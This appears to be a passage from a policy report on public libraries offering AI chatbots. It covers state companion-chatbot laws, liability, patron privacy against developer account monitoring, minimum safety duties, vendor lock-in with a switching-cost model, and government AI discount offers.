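American states have started to turn some of these duties into law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and require operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help. Ten add protections for minors. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, but Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that could easily include a library's general chatbot. Utah regulates mental health chatbots but isn't among the twelve, so BrAIny faces lighter rules than a similar service would in Colorado.

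The rules on chatbots and children's online safety are still changing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted. The House has passed a package of child safety bills and a Senate committee has advanced four competing proposals, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

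California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires a suicide protocol for all users. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires measures against sexual content and a reminder every three hours to take a break. In September the state enacted Adam's Law, which replaces the rules for minors. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The old rules for known minors appear to lapse in January, which would leave a six-month gap.

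Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California. It exempts colleges that offer one only for education and employers that offer one only to staff, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains no exemption for libraries. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general chatbots that can recall past conversations and meet a user's social needs. A library terminal that doesn't save patrons' chats may therefore fall outside the law, while a service that patrons use at home with saved chats is more likely to be covered.

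An operator under Adam's Law must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Determining age is awkward on a shared computer. California will require operating systems to pass the user's age bracket to apps, but the account on a library computer belongs to the library rather than the patron. For chatbots in a web browser, the state's proposed rules do not let users simply state their age. They accept methods such as government identification and facial analysis, but few librarians would want to scan a patron's face before the patron can ask about an eviction.

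Applying the children's protections to everyone would be less of a drawback for a library than for most companies. The default settings turn off memory and notifications, and limit use to one hour at a sitting and two hours a day. Library computer sessions often last only an hour already. Staff could probably check that a patron is an adult and provide a one-time code that lifts the time limits, without recording the patron's identity. Adults would lose more from the rule that the chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat an illness, although it could still tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

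The law also requires a risk assessment before launch and a way for outsiders to report incidents. Independent audits begin later, and operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from them until 2032. That exemption would cover a small library district, but perhaps not a large county that runs its own libraries. If a chatbot detects an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, the operator must notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. A library with no parent accounts could offer the crisis line. It would also have to keep any record it holds of such a conversation for three years, which conflicts with deleting everything when the patron signs out.

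Negligent violations can cost up to $5,000 for each affected child, so a library with 200 teenage users could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over some violations.

New York went further in October with New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except for tools confined to purposes such as customer service or research assistance. From 1 January 2027, operators may not let minors use chatbots that flatter them, claim to have emotions, or use personal information from an earlier session. Adults get the same restricted version until the operator has checked their age. At least one age-checking method must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator, which suits libraries better than California's draft rules do. The penalty is up to $25,000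 per violation.

The law defines operators mainly in business terms, so a town library might be exempt, but the many New York libraries that are nonprofit associations would have a weaker argument for exemption. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that California generally requires reasonable precautions, while New York may penalise a single bad output. He also cites a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a candy bar the next day. The chatbot might not be allowed to use its knowledge of the allergy to warn the child.

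In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objects that companies may withdraw or restrict educational tools, which would hurt poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor. The council represents businesses that would bear the cost, but the concern is plausible. Library staff who help with homework could make up for some of the loss.

### Who is liable

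American courts have given publishers strong protection when a book is wrong. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to two readers who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A library that lent the book would presumably have even stronger protection.

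Chatbots may not get the same protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of one family's case against Character.AI proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeals court could consider either point. Brinsa reports that Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicide.

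These lawsuits concern companies that build and run chatbots. No court appears to have decided what a library owes a patron when it hosts its own model. The library didn't train the model but did choose it, write its prompt and set its filters, so a lawyer could argue that the library helped to design the product. The library might not be able to shift liability to the model's developer, because open-weight licences generally disclaim any warranty.

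A library that offers a hosted model can share the blame with the company that runs it, but knows less about what it is offering. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that organisations that license a chatbot may have little knowledge of its design or control over it, and that this adds to their legal risk. A library should ask the supplier to cover claims that arise from the model itself. It probably can't shift the risk to patrons in New York, where the new law voids terms that require users to waive its protections in exchange for access.

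A public library may have immunity as part of local government. The rules vary, but many states protect policy decisions, such as whether to offer a chatbot, more firmly than careless operation. A county that ignored three reports of a wrong helpline number would be much more exposed to liability than one that had chosen its model reasonably. The risk is also greater when a library's chatbot describes the library's own services. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

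Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as the system's provider, even if the system is free to use. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Stricter rules apply to AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but a library chatbot that only explains the application form doesn't make such decisions.

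A revised EU directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so a tenant who lost money because the software gave a wrong deadline would have to rely on national law. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

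### Anonymous patrons and monitored accounts

AI developers prevent some misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. They also monitor accounts for patterns that a single message wouldn't reveal, suspend offenders, and verify customers' identities before allowing some sensitive uses. These measures depend on each account belonging to a person or organisation that can be held responsible for its use. Libraries, however, offer computers that many people share and promise not to record what each person asks.

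When patrons share an account, some can lose access because of what others do. Suppose one in 2,000 of Weber County's 16,100 sessions broke a developer's rules. The developer would see about eight violations a year from one account and might reasonably attribute them to one persistent offender, though eight different people were responsible. If it suspended the account, all the other patrons would lose the service too.

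A library can reduce this problem by attaching a random identifier to each session and sending it to the developer with the patron's questions. The developer can then block one session without interrupting the others. If the library discards the identifier when the patron signs out, nobody can use it to link that patron's sessions, but the developer also can't recognise someone who comes back.

An identifier derived from the library card would let the developer recognise repeat offenders, but it would also create a history of each patron's questions. A court might then order the library to reveal whose card it was. For ordinary writing, translation and form-filling, the small gain in safety does not justify this loss of privacy. ALA wants libraries to obtain informed consent before patrons use such tools, so the library should at least state on screen whether the developer monitors conversations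 for misuse.

A library should leave sensitive AI capabilities turned off at shared terminals and let the few patrons with a legitimate need for them, such as security researchers, apply to the developer under their own names. This departs from the principle that a library serves everyone equally, but verifying the library as a customer has little value when anyone could be using its terminals.

When a library runs an open-weight model, the developer does not monitor its use, and the library is responsible for filters, updates and complaints. Weber County therefore relies on its own guardrails, whereas OpenAI would share the work of protecting users if the county rented a model. A child or a person in crisis at the terminal depends on whatever protections the library has installed.

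### A minimum set of duties

A library with one IT manager can't run a safety department, but it should be ready to meet five duties before it offers a chatbot under its own name.

1. Test the service with people before launch. Twenty volunteers could each take an invented problem to the chatbot and write down what they would do next. If three in ten patrons were coming away with the wrong answer, the chance of all 20 volunteers getting it right would be less than one in a thousand. The volunteers should include teenagers if teenagers may use the service, and people who don't write English fluently.

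2. Start everyone on settings suitable for a child, with no memory between sessions and no romantic role-play. Adults can then ask for fewer restrictions where the law allows it. Barring minors altogether is simpler, but it sends teenagers back to whatever is on their phones.

3. Give every patron a way to reach a person. ALA asks for a clear path to human help and a named contact for concerns about AI. In the library this can be a button that calls a librarian, who needs to know how to respond to someone in distress and when to call emergency services. Delaware Libraries (2026) scheduled staff training on AI safety for September that included children and chatbots. Patrons at home need numbers for crisis, health and legal aid services that are open at that hour.

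4. Let anyone report an incident, including people who don't use the library, because a scam victim may live in another state. The form shouldn't require a name or a transcript. Someone should read reports every working day, pass faults in the model to the developer, and share the lessons with other libraries using it.

5. Give a person on duty the power to suspend the service immediately. If the chatbot starts giving out a dead helpline number on a Saturday, the branch manager should be able to turn it off without waiting for the IT manager or the board. The screen can then show the phone numbers and the way to the desk until somebody has fixed the fault and repeated the test.

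## Dependence on commercial AI companies

A library that suspends a faulty chatbot may want to replace it with another company's. It can do that easily unless it is locked in, meaning that switching suppliers would be so expensive or difficult that it accepts worse terms instead. For example, a library is locked in if it accepts two price rises to avoid retraining its staff, but not if it renews every year because it likes the service and could easily leave.

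### How lock-in develops

Lock-in often starts with a very low price. MeriTalk reports that in August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. The General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, arranged this and similar deals with other AI companies under a programme called OneGov. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, who argues that such prices make a purchase seem low-risk while the real costs "arrive later". Federal purchasing rules include a warning to officials about sellers who bid below cost to win later business. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws a similar warning from "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks early in the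 decade.

People then learn which requests work and where to find things in the product, and they would rather not learn again. A library that teaches classes on one company's chatbot adds to this reluctance, because changing suppliers makes both the lesson plans and the attendees' skills out of date. Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus raises the same difficulty for a whole country. Emerging Europe points out that Malta could not easily move people to a competitor without dismantling its literacy programme, and that nobody has explained who pays in the second year.

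Saved conversations also make it harder to switch to another chatbot. A tenant whose case has lasted four months may have a lease, a timeline and six drafts in one account. The tenant can copy the text elsewhere, but a new chatbot may not be able to identify which draft the court received. Tillipman said she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. Libraries that delete conversations at sign-out mostly avoid this problem, although they do so to protect privacy.

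Staff also come to depend on a supplier, because they learn its settings and typical mistakes and write system prompts that suit its models. If a library leaves all the technical work to the company for several years, it may no longer employ anyone who could judge a rival's product.

Once a customer depends on a product in these ways, the company can charge more. University contracts are an early test of whether companies do. California State University paid OpenAI $17 million for its first 18 months and will pay $13 million a year for the next three years, according to Local News Matters (2026). That is about 15% more per year. But LAist reports that the contract now covers 675,000 users instead of 500,000, so the yearly price per user fell from about $23 to $19. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* describes a 40% cut, from $240 to $144 a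 year, along with new daily limits and a weekly allotment of credits. Neither university has seen the simple price rise that critics predict, though heavy users at Davis may still get less for the money than before.

### When a library will stay

A library that compares costs will stay with its supplier as long as:

(P − A) × T < S

Switching to an equally good AI service saves a library money only if the total saving on the yearly price, over the years the library expects to use the new service, exceeds the one-off cost of switching. The current supplier can therefore charge more than its rival each year, by up to the switching cost divided by that number of years, before the library has a financial reason to leave.

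Suppose a county library with 60 staff changes suppliers, and an hour of staff time costs $50.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining 60 staff for four hours each | 240 | $12,000 |
| Marking 300 test answers from the new model | 25 | $1,250 |
| Rewriting the system prompt and class materials | 80 | $4,000 |
| Helping patrons move saved work | 100 | $5,000 |
| Total | 445 | $22,250 |

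Over three years, that lets the supplier charge about $7,400 a year more than a rival. Weber County would pay $13,100 a year to run its estimated 16,100 long AI sessions on GPT-6.2 Astra at half price. If the price then doubled while an equally good rival stayed at $13,100, staying would cost the library $39,300 more over three years, so it should leave.

The same sessions cost $328 a year on the small GPT-6 Luna. If that price rose tenfold, the library would pay about $8,900 extra over three years, still much less than the cost of switching. The provider of a cheap service can therefore raise its price by a very large percentage before a library has reason to switch, although the extra cost stays small.

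The formula omits patrons' time. If 1,000 people each spend half an hour learning the new service, they lose 500 hours, more than the staff do. A library that ignores those hours will switch too readily. But it may also switch too rarely, because managers tend to notice the trouble of moving more than a bill that rises a little each year.

### Donated computers and Google in schools

Libraries have accepted large gifts from the technology industry before. In 1997 Bill and Melinda Gates set up a foundation to connect American libraries to the internet and pledged $200 million, and Microsoft promised software that it valued at another $200 million. Copying the software cost Microsoft far less than the list price. By the end of 2003 the programme had put about 47,000 computers into nearly 11,000 libraries and trained many of their staff.

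The computers ran Windows, and critics saw the gifts as a way to recruit future customers. Most libraries kept using Windows, but so did most homes and offices, so this is little evidence that the donations locked libraries in. Libraries depended more clearly on continued funding, because the computers needed repairs and wore out within a few years. The foundation later gave grants for replacements, then wound down its library work in the 2010s. A library that accepts a free AI service from a company also has to consider who will pay for its replacement.

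Google has been more explicit about its hopes for schools. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'*, quotes an NBC News report on internal company documents. According to a slide from November 2020, by introducing children to Google's products in school, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." This is good evidence of what some people at Google wanted, but not of how many pupils stayed loyal.

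A supplier can change its terms without raising its price, as Google did with schools in November 2026. Schools that don't want AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, will lose Google Search entirely, according to *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026). Google's announcement, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), presents the new controls alongside a Guided Learning feature meant to encourage critical thinking. *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (CBS News, 2026) reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and other critics accuse the company of trying to pressure schools into using AI.

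The Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, blocked Google's AI features despite Google's threat to cut schools' search access, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district didn't formally announce the change, which surprised parents and students. If it loses Google Search, it can use another search engine, so it isn't completely locked in. But teachers who have built lessons around Google's products will have to revise those lessons, and a much smaller library district would have less chance of getting Google to reconsider.

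### OpenAI's offer to governments

OpenAI replaced its $1 deal with an offer that also covers state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the terms, which run from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. The company waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, halves its usage charges and requires no minimum purchase. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* says each agency places and pays for its own order, so the federal government isn't buying AI for libraries.

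GSA's *Buy SI*, which uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI, listed these offers on 25 November:

| Company | Price | Who can buy | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Federal only | February 2027 |
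| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Federal only | March 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Federal only | March 2027 |

Most public libraries probably qualify as buyers. GSA's eligibility rules for state and local purchasers cover governments and their "instrumentalities", such as school systems and municipal water districts. Libraries aren't among the examples, but a department of an eligible county generally qualifies with the county. An independent library district is similar enough to a water district that it should qualify too. A library run by a private nonprofit has a weaker case, even if taxes pay for it, and should ask GSA for a decision before budgeting for the discount. Federal law also lets companies choose whether to sell to state and local buyers through these contracts (OpenJurist, *40 USC 502*).

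It is less clear whether a library may use the offer for its patrons. OpenAI describes the beneficiaries as public servants, a workforce it puts at about 23 million. Its agreement with California, announced on 4 December, likewise covers state and local government employees, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. A librarian could therefore use ChatGPT to plan a class, but might breach the terms by letting a patron use the account.

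The programming interface is more promising. OpenAI (2026) includes it in the offer, and a library could use it to run its own chat page at half price. But the discount applies only to "eligible" usage, and it is unclear from OpenAI's public descriptions whether questions from the public qualify. A library should get a written answer from OpenAI. For Weber County's long Astra sessions, the discount would save $13,100 a year.

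Neither OpenAI nor GSA has published a price for 2029. GSA (2026) states that it renews expiring agreements "where appropriate". Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists further terms, including a review after one year and "most-favored pricing", which generally means that similar customers can't get a lower price. This doesn't protect a library from a price rise that affects all of them. Because the discount is a percentage, the bill would go up if OpenAI raised its list price during the term.

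If the offer lapses and list prices haven't changed, the usage bill will double on 1 January 2029, and the $15 monthly fee will return for each staff account. With 60 accounts, the fee comes to $10,800 a year. Anthropic's discount ends at about the same time, so a library that planned to switch to Claude may find that both prices have risen. In the formula, A rises with P, so the library stays. The library would do better to negotiate in early 2028, while both companies still want its business for the following years.

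The promotional prices may last longer than planned. Google's Gemini deal expired on 15 November 2026 and the company extended it again, as Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Competition gives companies a reason to keep prices low, but a library can't rely on an extension when it sets its budget.

### When a model disappears

A supplier can also stop providing a model altogether. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company, under export controls, to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days, which is longer than many tenants have to answer an eviction notice.

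The order concerned only foreign nationals, but American customers lost the models too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. The law firm advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. This would be very awkward for libraries, whose patrons include immigrants and visitors. Asking for passports would drive many of them away from a service meant partly for them. If a later order let American citizens keep a model, many libraries would have to choose between checking patrons' nationality and giving up the model.

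Libraries could have coped with the June order fairly easily, because it affected only two models and most patrons' questions could have gone to an older Claude model or to another company's model. A library that had written its instructions for several models could have switched the same afternoon, while one with a contract for a single model might have had to put a notice on the screen saying the service was unavailable.

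Commercial decisions can also end a service. Google gave some users a free version of Google Apps from 2006 and discontinued it in 2022. Those users sued, but a federal judge ruled that their contract allowed Google to end the free version and that doing so wasn't unfair under California law (Cooley, *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action*, 2026). Cooley represented Google, but the outcome isn't in dispute.

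### Whether libraries strengthen the companies

Libraries that teach people to use a commercial chatbot will send the company some new customers. If a library introduces 1,000 people to ChatGPT and 5% of them later subscribe at $20 a month, OpenAI gains $12,000 a year, nearly as much as Weber County would pay for its half-price sessions. The true rate may be lower, since many library patrons can't afford a subscription. California State University's contract makes it easier for OpenAI to gain subscribers this way, because students can keep using ChatGPT for up to a year after they graduate, by which time some will have jobs and be able to afford it.

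A company that gains subscribers in this way has a reason to offer libraries a good price, and libraries can negotiate more effectively together. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said in a webinar that agencies that buy separately end up with duplicate purchases, different terms and less power to negotiate. GSA attributes about $1.4 billion of savings to its AI agreements, which cover roughly 3.5 million employees. If it measured those savings against list prices, the figure is too high, because agencies would be unlikely to have bought AI for so many people at $400 per employee. Tillipman thinks the government has weakened its bargaining position, because agencies now depend on tools they got for almost nothing.

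Public provision can also help sustain alternatives to commercial AI companies. A library that runs open models, or pays a public service such as the one that hosts Apertus, gives that supplier income and teaches its own staff skills they can use elsewhere. On the earlier estimate for Luna, national spending would be about $730,000 a year, which is too little to sustain a frontier developer but enough to pay a few engineers to keep a shared service running.

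Whether a library increases dependence on a single AI company depends mainly on what it buys and teaches. A library that offers free accounts with one company, uses lessons written by that company and shows patrons no other model will recruit customers for it. A class that puts the same question to three models gives patrons practice in comparing them and makes it easier for the library to drop any one of them.

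### Keeping a way out

A library can offer several models through its own web page. Many suppliers accept questions in the same technical format, so switching to a new model takes only a small software change. Staff and patrons keep the interface they know, which removes much of the $12,000 retraining cost in the example. The library still has to test the new model, because a prompt that works well with one model may get evasive answers from another. This arrangement can also cost more than a subscription. Tan and colleagues report that developers who use leading coding agents through an independent interface pay several times what a direct subscription costs, so letting patrons write software through the library's page could become expensive.

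Patrons should be able to download their conversations in a common format, with the documents they uploaded. Before signing a contract, the library should test this by exporting a long conversation and trying to continue it in a rival product. The text will usually transfer, but a company may not export what its system has inferred about the user, and a rival may have no way to import those inferences.

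Joint purchasing gives small libraries better terms and lets them share the cost of lawyers and testing. A state library could negotiate with two or three companies and let each branch choose. If it negotiates with only one, a problem with that company cuts off service to every library in the state on the same day. Large buyers may also agree to terms that suit offices better than libraries. In August, companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a GSA draft contract clause that might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A library that also wants to use open models should check the conditions attached to a federal discount.

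Tillipman advises agencies to secure terms before they depend on a product, because "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". The most useful ones for a library are:

- a maximum price for the first renewal, in dollars and not as a discount
- the right to cancel each year, which California State University obtained
- several months' notice before the company withdraws a model or adds a feature the library can't turn off
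- continued access for 60 days after the contract ends, so that patrons can retrieve their work
- a monthly spending limit

The last of these matters because OpenAI and Anthropic charge by use under their GSA offers. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that "a small group of power users" can account for much of the cost. In a library, ten patrons building software could use up the money meant for hundreds of people who need help with letters and forms. A contract can't make a company supply a model that the government has ordered it to withdraw, but it can require a substitute or a refund. A company may also refuse to change its standard terms for a small library.

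A library can keep an open-weight model in reserve for the cases that contracts can't cover. It can open an account with a company that hosts open models and pay by the token only when it uses one, which avoids keeping a $10,000 computer idle. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models can be revoked, so the library should also keep its own copy of the weights and choose a model with a permissive licence. They also warn that open models often have weaker safety training than closed ones, and that downloaded weights come without search tools, regular updates or any guarantee of service.

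An untested backup model may fail when the library needs it. Staff could run the whole service on the open model for one quiet morning every three months, with the usual helpline, filters and housing sources connected. They would learn which tasks it can't do, and patrons would see it before the library had to rely on it because the main supplier doubled its price or had to switch off a model.
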